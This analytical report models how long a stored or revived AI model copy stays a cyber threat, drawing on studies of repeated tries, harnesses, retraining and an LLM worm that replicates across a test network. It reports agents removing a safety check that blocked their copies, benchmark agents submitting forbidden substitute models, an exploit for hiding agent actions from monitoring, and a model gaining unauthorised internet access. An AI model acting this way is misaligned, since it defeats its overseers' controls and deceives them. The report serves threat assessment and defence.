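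A model split across home computers would run slowly over the internet. If 31 computers each held part of the model and every transfer between them took 50 milliseconds, one token would take about 1.5 seconds and a 10,000-token answer more than four hours. The computers could work on many answers at once, so they might still produce a lot of text. But each attack would proceed very slowly, giving defenders more time to notice it. Computers in the same building would largely avoid the transfer delay.

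### Trying the same task many times

Because a model's output is partly random, one that fails at a task may succeed on another try. If every try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1%, 100 tries give a 63% chance of success. If *p* is zero, no number of tries helps.

Suppose an operator can afford ten tries today. If computing costs fall by 30% a year, the same money will buy about 60 tries in five years and 350 in ten.

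| Chance of success per try | 10 tries (today) | 60 tries (in five years) | 350 tries (in ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cheaper computing therefore makes the most difference for tasks that the old model can do, but only rarely.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated tries could help the models of the time. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one try at each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the day repaired 43% in a single try. On a set of programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of those problems even with 10,000 tries, so for them *p* was zero or very close to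 it.

The same results show why the formula is usually too optimistic. If every try had given DeepSeek a 15.9% chance of repairing each fault, 30 tries would have repaired more than 99% of them, but even 250 tries actually left 44% unrepaired. The 15.9% is an average, and the model had a good chance on some faults and almost none on others. Tries with the same weights tend to fail for the same reason, such as the model never having learned a technique that the repair needs.

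Attempts against a real target also affect one another. In a test, each attempt can start on a fresh copy of the target, but on a hospital's network, a failed login may lock the account or alert someone, making the next attempt less likely to work.

Extra tries are also of little use without a way to recognise success. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics problems, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they used automatic methods to pick one answer for each problem, the share of correct picks rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Hackers rarely have this difficulty, because they can test a stolen password by trying to log in. A phishing email may take days to produce a result, and a model that gives advice on a laboratory procedure may never receive the result.

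### Hacking tests with larger budgets

A model can also use extra computing on one long attempt, detecting its mistakes and trying other approaches. Testers usually limit such attempts to a fixed number of tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved more tasks when the limit rose to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit passed 10 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

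McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and found that all of them, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, stopped making progress before it had used its budget of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. More computing may therefore keep improving an old model's results on short tasks without helping it on a complete attack.

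Few of the models in these tests are old. Sonnet 4.5 had been out for less than a year, and AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens on the simulated network. The network was also easier to attack than most real ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it had no active defences and that the model started with access to it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) allows a rough comparison between the gains from cheaper computing and those from newer models. It measures the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For one recent frontier model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. If an operator spent the same amount of money each year, it would take more than eight years for falling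 hardware costs alone to let them afford that twentyfold increase in tokens. Newer models made the same sixfold gain in task length in about a year, based on AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length doubled every 4.7 months.

But an attacker could have spent $10 running the old model on the day it went into storage instead of waiting eight years, so much of this gain was available from the start, and tests with small budgets missed it. Falling costs matter more for very long tasks. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens to do an hour of human work and billions to do a week's, provided it can do the work at all.

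### When the targets have improved too

Better defences lower the chance that each try succeeds. At constant spending, an operator can afford about 43% more tries every year, which offsets a 30% yearly fall in that chance. If defences improve fast enough to halve the chance in less than about two years, the old model's expected number of successes falls despite the cheaper computing.

Owners who patch within weeks are far ahead of the fall in computing costs, but the slowest owners may not be. Suppose the share of machines open to an old model fell by 37% a year, as Conficker infections did in the median country. If the model attacked more machines each year as computing got cheaper, its successes would fall by only about 10% a year. If the share instead fell by 23% a year, as infections did in the slowest countries, its successes would rise by about 10% a year. This assumes that computing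 costs limit the attacker. Extra attempts are worth less if defenders detect and block them.

Defenders can also use cheap computing to find flaws first. When AISI had several frontier models attack its own systems, every model found something worth patching, and AISI expects to find more with larger budgets. Suppose an old model has a 1% chance per try of finding a certain flaw. An attacker with 100 tries finds it 63% of the time. If the defender first runs the same model 100 times and fixes the flaw if it turns up, the attacker's chance falls to 23%. If the defender runs it 1,000 times, the attacker's chance is practically zero.

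It would make sense for the defender to look for flaws with the old weights as well as a newer model. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests, so a newer model could miss a flaw that the old one would find. If nobody at a clinic checks for flaws this way, every extra try that the attacker can afford still adds to the chance of a successful attack.

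## How new tools and retraining improve an old model

More computing doesn't help a model that lacks a fact it needs. Every model has a training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data, and its weights contain nothing about later events. A model with a cutoff in early 2025 has no information about a flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026 or a program released that summer. It can also make confident errors, such as using a command that has since changed.

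An operator can improve an old model by giving it new tools, which leaves its weights unchanged, or by retraining it, which changes them. Tools are usually cheaper and work immediately. Retraining can build skills that the model can't get from documents, but researchers disagree about how much it can improve an old model.

### Giving an old model new information

A harness can search the web or a collection of documents for passages that match the current problem and add them to the model's input. This technique, called retrieval, doesn't teach the model anything permanently, but the model can use a passage in its input much as it uses something it learned in training. Whoever restarts an old copy can keep its documents up to date without changing the weights.

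It is easy to give an old model facts it lacks if somebody has written them down, but harder to give it skills it lacks. A model that has never seen a certain kind of system has to understand a document about it and then apply that document without mistakes.

An old model may not need new information to attack neglected machines. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, one machine had the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, for which a patch had been available months before the outbreak. The worm took over that machine in 8 of 30 attempts, even though its model's knowledge was out of date.

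### The adaptive worm experiment

The worm comes closest to testing a revived copy, because it combined an older model with a newer harness. Guan and colleagues took an open-weight model published in 2025 and ran it on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, without retraining it. They released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without help. Each run took place on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated Linux servers, Windows computers and devices such as cameras and printers.

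On average, the worm correctly identified a flaw on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the share of machines taken over among those where the worm had identified the flaw.

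Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training cutoff. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts:

| Flaw disclosed in 2026 | Attempts | Took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Marimo, a programming notebook | 27 | 13 |
| Copy Fail, in Linux | 23 | 13 |
| Dirty Frag, in Linux | 17 | 15 |

That is a success rate of 61%, compared with 44% for all the worm's attempts to take control of a machine, so a flaw's date alone didn't stop the model from exploiting it. But for the two Linux flaws, the harness supplied public instructions for exploiting them, so the model didn't have to work out an attack from a brief warning. The published exploit for Dirty Frag also works nearly every time. The test shows that an older model can follow new instructions, which is easier than discovering how to use a new flaw. The test is still realistic,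 since such instructions often appear quickly. Attackers were using the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure.

Other results from the experiment suggest where giving a model documents is not enough. Once the worm had identified a flaw, it succeeded 63–72% of the time in the two categories that mostly involved familiar Linux services, but 34–49% of the time in the other three, which included attacks on Windows. Guan and colleagues attribute the weaker Windows results partly to training data, which mostly describe administering Windows through graphical menus instead of typed commands. An old model could have similar trouble with any system that became common after its cutoff. The gap between the model and the newest flaws was only about a year, and nobody has run the same test with a gap of five or ten years.

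The network was also much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, none had software to detect or block intruders, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case on their website and say that even basic division of a network into segments would substantially limit the worm. The results therefore don't show how well the worm would find a few weak machines among many strong ones.

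Persistence mattered a great deal. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts to take over one machine, but needed 54 attempts to take over another once. On an undefended network, failed attempts only slowed it down.

In the main runs, the worm's copies also didn't each set up the model on captured hardware. They shared the researchers' GPUs, because only 30 were available for 15 simultaneous runs. In a separate test with 32 attempts, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs. It got the model running and launched a copy in 68.8% of attempts. When a copy could use a model already running elsewhere, the success rate was 93.8%. The worm can therefore copy both itself and the model, though less reliably and perhaps more slowly than the main results imply.

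### How much the harness contributes

The harness divided each attack into stages and recorded what the model had found. It also called the model separately to plan, check the plan against earlier failures, act and judge progress. This helped the small model avoid some of its usual mistakes, such as repeating an approach that had already failed or forgetting a password it had discovered.

Guan and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness, not the raw ability of the model, limits what such systems can do. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they report no runs with a simpler harness and say only that an agent with a single set of instructions and free use of its tools "fails rapidly". Their failure data suggest that the model's ability was also a limit. Two-thirds of the failed attempts to exploit a correctly identified flaw went wrong because the model wasn't precise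 enough and produced faulty code or commands, even though the harness had given it enough information.

The harness's contribution is clearer in the step where the model installs the worm on new machines. The model kept making errors there, so the researchers packaged the routine parts into ready-made tools. With these tools, the model copied itself to 88% of the machines it had captured. The researchers give no success rate without the tools, so the size of the gain is unknown.

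Better comparisons come from a different task, retraining small language models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents do this and scored the results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later used the same test and added new harnesses. Each row of the table compares two harnesses for the same model. A score of 7.5 means the agent achieved nothing.

| Model controlling the agent | General harness | Specialised harness, or the developer's own |
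|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 7.5 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | 26.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | 39.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

GLM-4.7 had the most striking result for anyone worried about old copies. It was useless at this task in a general harness, but in one with a tool for producing training data, it scored slightly higher than the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 did in its developer's standard harness (32.9). The exact gain is uncertain because the two GLM-4.7 scores come from separate papers and the lower one comes from a single set of runs. But the gain is large enough to show that a poor test result from the year a model was stored can badly underestimate it.

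Changing the harness can also make no difference, as the Opus 4.5 row shows. Newer models benefit too, since GLM-5.2 with a specialised harness still outperformed GLM-4.7 with one.

*TrainExplorer* also measures how much reading helps. Its agents choose training methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and change one thing at a time. On one of the small models, the complete system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning step that draws on the library. Access to recent methods therefore helped an agent that would otherwise have kept to the methods it knew, and an old model needs this kind of help most.

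### Harnesses that improve themselves

A restarted copy might also improve its own harness. Guan and colleagues' worm occasionally rewrote parts of its code without being told to. In some cases, a safety check wrongly stopped new copies from starting, and the agent that had launched them found the check and removed it. The researchers' main containment was outside the worm's reach and held.

In a forum discussion of the experiment, one participant argued that people underestimate where this could lead, because a large group of agents could try many harnesses and prompts, and copies with better ones would spread further. They compared this to human history, in which tools and culture improved enormously while the brain stayed nearly the same. Another participant objected that a human brain learns throughout life, whereas a model's weights are frozen.

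The objection weakens the analogy but doesn't refute the argument, because notes and code can preserve what the weights can't. The slowness of the process is a stronger reason for doubt. The worm spread slowly even on a small network without defences, so comparing many variants in the real world would take a long time and give defenders many chances to notice. As Segerie expected, an old copy will probably gain more from tools that people publish. The possibility still weakens Ngo's 2024 argument that rogue models would have to match the laboratories' pace of improvement, since some of that improvement needs no training.

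### An early estimate of the gain

Researchers knew before the current agents existed that a finished model could be improved. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it differently and choosing the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold.

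A gain of this kind makes up for a limited period in storage. If a technique is worth a factor of *G* and the computing used to train leading models grows by a factor of *g* each year, the technique offsets this number of years of growth:

*T* = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*)

If training computing grew fourfold a year, for example, a fivefold gain would offset about 1.2 years of that growth, and a twentyfold gain about 2.2 years. The old model would then fall behind again unless someone found further techniques. This calculation overstates how far the old model would catch up, because newer models can use the same techniques, but it also leaves out gains from combining several of them.

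Davidson and colleagues did no experiments and studied the models of 2023, so their factors may not apply to a model stored today. Their finding that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training will probably hold for longer. For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, that would be less than $780,000. A criminal gang or a small company could afford this, although neither could have trained the model from scratch.

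### Two ways to retrain a model

The first way is to train the old model on examples of good work. Experts can write the examples, but it is often cheaper to collect them from a stronger model, as in distillation. Training adjusts the old model's weights to make similar answers more likely. If the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the old model can learn from the steps as well as the results.

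The second way is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. In the version that works best for mathematics and programming, a program checks each answer and gives a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then changes the weights to raise the average reward:

*J* = average of *r* over all problems and attempts

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely and its unsuccessful ones less likely. It needs a way to check answers and some successes to learn from, but no teacher. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, all the rewards are 0 and it learns nothing from that problem.

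As with repeated tries, success is easier to check in hacking than in phishing or laboratory work, because a practice machine can confirm a break-in automatically.

A small amount of retraining can already make a model better at hacking. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which better prompts and self-training improved a model with 32 billion weights by more than 40%. This took eight hours of computing on an H100 GPU, which would cost $20 to $24 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues use.

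### AI agents that retrain older models

Retraining used to require people with rare skills, but AI agents are learning to do it. Rank and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a small language model, a task to improve it on, internet access and one H100 GPU for ten hours. The agent has to find training data and write the code. The test uses four models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and seven tasks ranging from school arithmetic to medical advice.

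The small models start out as base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. They score 7.5 on average, with harder tasks counting for more, compared with 51.1 for the developers' own finished versions. In March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2. The ICML conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 for the best agent. By November, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 36.2, and the system in *TrainExplorer* had reached 39.0 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

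Much of the early improvement was less impressive than it looks, because base models often fail by not giving their answers in the required form. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1 without retraining, only about five points below the best retrained models in March. Later results are well above that level, so better formatting can't fully explain them.

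| Task | Base model | Base model with examples | Retrained by *TrainExplorer*'s system | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 1.5 | 1.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Difficult science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Medical advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
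| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 29.2 |

Retraining worked best for calling tools, a narrow skill in which the model must produce a command in exactly the right form. It helped much less with competition mathematics. On the science questions, even the developers' versions did not score much above the 25% expected from guessing. A few hours of retraining can make a small model reliable at a well-defined job, but not a strong reasoner.

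Most stored copies are finished models, not base models, so the large gains over a base model overstate what their owners can expect. A fairer comparison is with the developer's own finished version, which agents beat in three cases in individual runs. In one, an agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. The other two were a gain on tool calling with a different model (91% against 84%) and a small gain on science questions (33% against 31%).

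Google had to build a model that could do many things, while the agent had to improve only one. Someone reviving an old model for crime would be in the agent's position. They could train it to break into servers even if that made it worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry.

Ten hours on an H100 cost at most about $30. In one example, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's programming score from 0% to 37% in just over nine hours, with $4.62 in Claude fees. Retraining larger models would cost far more, because training a model requires much more GPU memory than running it. The developers also put more work into their own versions, which typically take thousands of GPU-hours.

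These results make it unlikely that an old copy would retrain itself well without help. In the March tests, several weaker agents failed to improve the small models they were given. If a newer agent does the work, the operator already has a better model than the one being retrained. Some agents in the tests took a similar shortcut, which the rules forbade, by downloading the developer's finished version and submitting it instead of training the model they had received. A criminal has no such rule to follow and can replace the old model with the newer one.

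An operator may still retrain an old model because the newer one is too large for the available computers, or to keep something specific to the old weights. If size is the problem, though, a newer small model will usually be a better starting point.

### Whether retraining has a ceiling

If retraining could only bring out abilities that a model already had, the stored weights would set an upper limit on the threat. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a limit for reinforcement learning. They compared base models with retrained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They gave each model *k* attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

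The retrained models did better with one attempt, in one case by almost 30 percentage points, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its retrained version when each had 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning had made the model much more likely to find certain solutions but less likely to try others.

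A model can reach the right number by luck if it guesses often enough, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 arithmetic problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained a correct line of reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues tested the methods of the time and did not claim that the limit is permanent. They suggested that longer training, or practice in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many steps, might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its base version when trained with a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, usually starting with easier ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model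 receives no reward on problems it always fails. With a curriculum, if solving easier problems helps the model occasionally solve harder ones, it starts to receive rewards on those too.

The dispute is about whether training can create abilities, and it remains open. For the threat from an old copy, the undisputed half of the finding may matter more. Turning a rare success into a frequent one is a major gain for an attacker who can't afford many failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each failure alerts the defender with probability *d*, the chance of getting in before an alert is:

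*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *d* at 10%, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 34% chance of getting in unnoticed. If reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 50%, that chance would be 91%. The hospital would be in much greater danger even though the model had gained no new abilities.

The finding also means that the gains from cheaper computing and from reinforcement learning partly overlap. Both depend on solutions that the old model finds only occasionally. Cheaper computing allows more attempts at finding one, and reinforcement learning helps the model find one in fewer attempts. Multiplying the two gains would therefore count some successes twice.

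Distillation is less limited by what the old model can already do. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's reasoning can add solutions that the base model did not produce even with many attempts. One of the models they analysed was a small Qwen model from Alibaba that the Chinese company DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The stored weights therefore do not firmly limit how capable an old model can become if a stronger model is available to train it.

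An attacker who can download a teacher model can use it directly, so distillation adds to the threat mainly when the teacher is too large to run where the old model runs, or when the attacker had only brief access to a closed teacher. In the second case, the attacker could collect the teacher's answers and keep using what the old model learned from them after losing access. A small model may still be unable to learn everything a large teacher can do.

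### Whether a retrained copy is still the same threat

Retraining can change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. If a stored model was dangerous because it kept trying to escape human control, training it on a well-behaved model's answers might weaken that tendency, while training it on successful attacks might strengthen it or add new harmful habits. Someone who wants a better hacking tool may not care, but the difference matters for the added threat, because unusual goals are one of the few things an old copy has that newer models may lack. If heavy retraining removes those goals, the copy is in effect a new model, and its owner could probably have built a better one from newer weights. If the goals survive, the copy still poses the old threat and is more capable. A fingerprint that outlasts the retraining can show where the weights came from, but defenders would have to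 test the copy's behaviour again to find out whether its goals survived.

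## How fast the threat fades

Patching, better detection and newer AI models reduce the threat from an old copy, while cheaper computing, better harnesses and retraining increase it. This reference uses its own rough model to illustrate how long the decline takes and which of these factors matters most. Most of the model's inputs are assumptions.

### A formula for the fading time

Suppose somebody stores a copy of the world's best model on the day it comes out. Three numbers then determine how long the copy stays dangerous to a given target:

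- *g* is the speed at which the frontier rises, in points of ability per year;
- *u* is the copy's revival gain, in the same points;
- *L* is the target's defence lag in years, so the target can withstand any attack by the frontier model of *L* years earlier.

If the frontier stood at *F* on the day of storage, the revived copy has an ability of *F* + *u*. After *t* years, the target can withstand a model with an ability of *F* + *g*(*t* − *L*). The copy falls behind when the two are equal, which happens after *T* years:

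*T* = *L* + *u*/*g*

The frontier needs *u*/*g* years to overtake the revived copy, and protection at that level needs another *L* years to reach the target.

If *g* = 15 and *u* = 7.5, a bank that stays half a year behind the frontier is safe from the copy after one year, and a clinic that stays five years behind is safe after 5.5 years. Without any revival gain, both times would be six months shorter, so the clinic's long wait is due almost entirely to its lag.

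A gain of 7.5 points equals six months of progress at this pace. One participant in the August 2026 forum discussion claimed that specialised harnesses reliably improve a model by about that much, but gave no data. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed could add more, about 1.2 to 2.2 years of progress by the earlier calculation. The bank would then be safe after 1.7 to 2.7 years, and the clinic after 6.2 to 7.2. These times are probably too long, because frontier models also improve through better training methods and would therefore overtake the copy sooner.

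### Using a capability index for scale

The figure of 15 points a year comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's test results into one score. Each score uses at least four results from a set of more than three dozen tests, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Using 14 instead of 15 adds about two weeks to the times for the bank and the clinic.

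The frontier's pace has varied considerably. It took 18 months to rise 7.5 points above GPT-4's release score of 126.2, but seven months to rise the same amount above GPT-5's score of 150. The table applies the formula to both models, assuming somebody stored each one at release and each has a revival gain of 7.5 points.

| Stored model | Release | Frontier is 7.5 points higher | Bank is safe | Clinic is safe |
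|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2029 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 | March 2031 |

Faster progress made GPT-5 obsolete against the bank in 13 months, compared with two years for GPT-4. But the clinic would still wait several years for protection from either model.

Future scores are uncertain too. If the trend continues, Epoch AI expects a frontier model released at the start of 2027 to score about 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. That range spans ten points, or eight months of progress. An eight-month error is large for a bank that expects to be safe after a year, but small for the clinic.

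The index does not measure threat, and a higher score can matter for one step of an attack but not for another. In the Palisade Research experiment, models had to break into a server and install another model there. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all broke in nearly every time. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 usually failed at the installation, even though Opus 4.5 scored 7 points higher on the index. Opus 4.6 scored only 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 and usually succeeded.

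### When the revival gain keeps growing

So far, the copy has received a single improvement of fixed size. If new tools and cheaper chips keep appearing, a copy restarted later will gain more. Let the gain grow by *h* points a year, so that after *t* years it is *u* + *ht*. The copy then falls behind after:

*T* = (*gL* + *u*) / (*g* − *h*)

With *h* = 5, the bank is safe after 1.5 years and the clinic after 8.25. The clinic's time grows much more because the copy keeps improving while the clinic waits for protection. Each extra year of defence lag now adds *g*/(*g* − *h*) years to the fading time, or 1.5 years in this example.

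| Frontier's rise *g* | Starting gain *u* | Growth of the gain *h* | Bank (*L* = 0.5) | Clinic (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 1 year | 5.5 years |
| 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.5 years | 8.25 years |
| 15 | 7.5 | 10 | 3 years | 16.5 years |
| 15 | 7.5 | 15 | never | never |

Cheaper computing alone probably contributes little to *h*. In the earlier comparison based on AISI's hacking tests, falling hardware costs take more than eight years to produce the gain that newer models made in about one. Cheaper computing therefore improves the copy at about an eighth of the frontier's pace, which would make *h* a little under 2. The bank's time would then be 1.1 years and the clinic's 6.3.

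For *h* to reach 5, better harnesses and retraining would have to supply the rest. This is possible for some tasks, since the tests of harnesses found effects ranging from no improvement to a very large one. But a single jump from a better harness belongs in *u*, and adds to *h* only if jumps of similar size follow every year.

If *h* equals *g*, the copy never falls behind. Someone would have to improve the old weights as fast as the leading laboratories improve their newest models, which Ngo thought a rogue AI could not do. The strongest reason to doubt him is that the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card have stayed within about a year of the frontier, so small models can improve at nearly the frontier's pace. But those are new models that companies trained from scratch, and nobody has shown that yearly retraining could improve one set of old weights as quickly.

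A restarted copy could also get the same effect by downloading a newer model. If the best open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, a copy that switches to them would be roughly level with the bank and could always attack the clinic, which is five years behind. The clinic would face this danger even without the old copy.

### Slower progress and the pauses of 2026

If the revival gain stayed fixed and the frontier rose by only 7.5 points a year, close to its pace before April 2024, the bank would be safe after 1.5 years and the clinic after six years, six months later in each case. Slower progress matters much more if the revival gain keeps growing. With *h* = 5, halving the frontier's pace raises the bank's time from 1.5 to 4.5 years and the clinic's from 8.25 to 18. But *h* would probably also fall if the frontier slowed, because some of the tools that improve old models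 come from frontier models.

If the frontier stopped rising on the day of storage, the bank and the clinic would eventually match that day's best model, but the revived copy would stay 7.5 points ahead of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training for safety reasons in 2026, though for much shorter periods. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company intended to release next. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

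In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI claims the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

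UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that in late November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which means January 2027 at the earliest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had also interrupted some training in the summer.

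These pauses change the model's results very little. A pause delays the frontier by at most its own length, so OpenAI's two pauses would together add at most 25 days to the time an old copy's threat takes to fade, and Anthropic's six-week pause at most six weeks. The effect is probably smaller, because other companies kept training and the frontier is set by the best model from any company. Epoch AI's analysis uses data from 1 September, which is too early to show whether the pauses slowed the trend.

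A pause can also prevent new copies from being added to those already stored. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a delay of more than a month, during which Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights from theft. The delay would prolong the threat from existing copies by at most a few weeks. If it prevented the theft of a frontier model, it prevented a new copy whose threat would have taken the full time to fade. That seems worth the delay, though outsiders can't tell whether the protection works.

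Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses any new frontier model to develop later ones. Between November 2025 and July 2026, it released a version of Claude Opus about every 60 days. If each version had to wait for the previous one and all other work stopped during the wait, the gap between versions would grow to 74 days and *g* would fall from 15 to about 12. The bank and the clinic would each become safe about six weeks later than they would without the wait. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Under the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would halve *g*, and a 90-day wait would lower it to 6.

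These are upper limits, because research continues during the wait and the frontier would slow this much only if every leading company adopted the rule. If the revival gain is fixed, even a 90-day wait would raise the bank's time to only 1.75 years. Concern about old copies is therefore a weak argument against waits of this length.

### Pausing defence instead of training

A ban on using new models for defence would have a very different effect, because it increases *L*. Suppose the ban is permanent and takes effect one year after the copy was stored, and the revival gain stays at 7.5 points. By then the frontier is 15 points above its level on the day of storage.

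| Permanent rule from year one | Bank (*L* = 0.5) | Clinic (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | safe after 1 year | safe after 5.5 years |
| No new training, but existing models still defend | safe after 1 year | safe after 5.5 years |
| Training continues, but nobody installs new defences | safe after 1 year | never safe |

Stopping training makes no difference here, because models that can protect the clinic already exist by year one. Timing matters in the second row, because stopping training on the day of storage would leave the revived copy permanently ahead. The result also changes if the revival gain keeps growing. With *h* = 5, the copy would match the frozen frontier after 1.5 years and then move ahead of it.

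OpenAI continued defensive work during its September pause in training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment before it resumed training. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its services. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

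One of the flaws shows that defences can lag even when developers have the skill to fix a problem. It was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software such as Node.js. Brotli's developers corrected the error in February 2026, before anyone knew it created a security risk, but they published updated versions only after OpenAI reported the risk. Users who relied on official releases therefore went months without the fix. A better AI model could have shortened that wait only if somebody had used it to look for the risk.

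Anthropic's recent measures may shorten its own lag but lengthen other organisations' lags. It found and removed more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems, partly because the training delay freed staff. UNN also reports that the company has suspended the public release of new frontier models. Defenders can still use the existing models, and a suspension of a few months won't affect a clinic that is five years behind, though it might affect a bank that normally adopts each new model quickly.

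### Cyber attack

The formula fits hacking better than other kinds of harm, because a model that is better at breaking into software is usually also better at finding the flaws that defenders need to repair.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster one. Two years after a frontier model is stored, new frontier models could complete tasks eight times as long as the stored model can if the November rate holds, or 34 times as long if the February rate holds.

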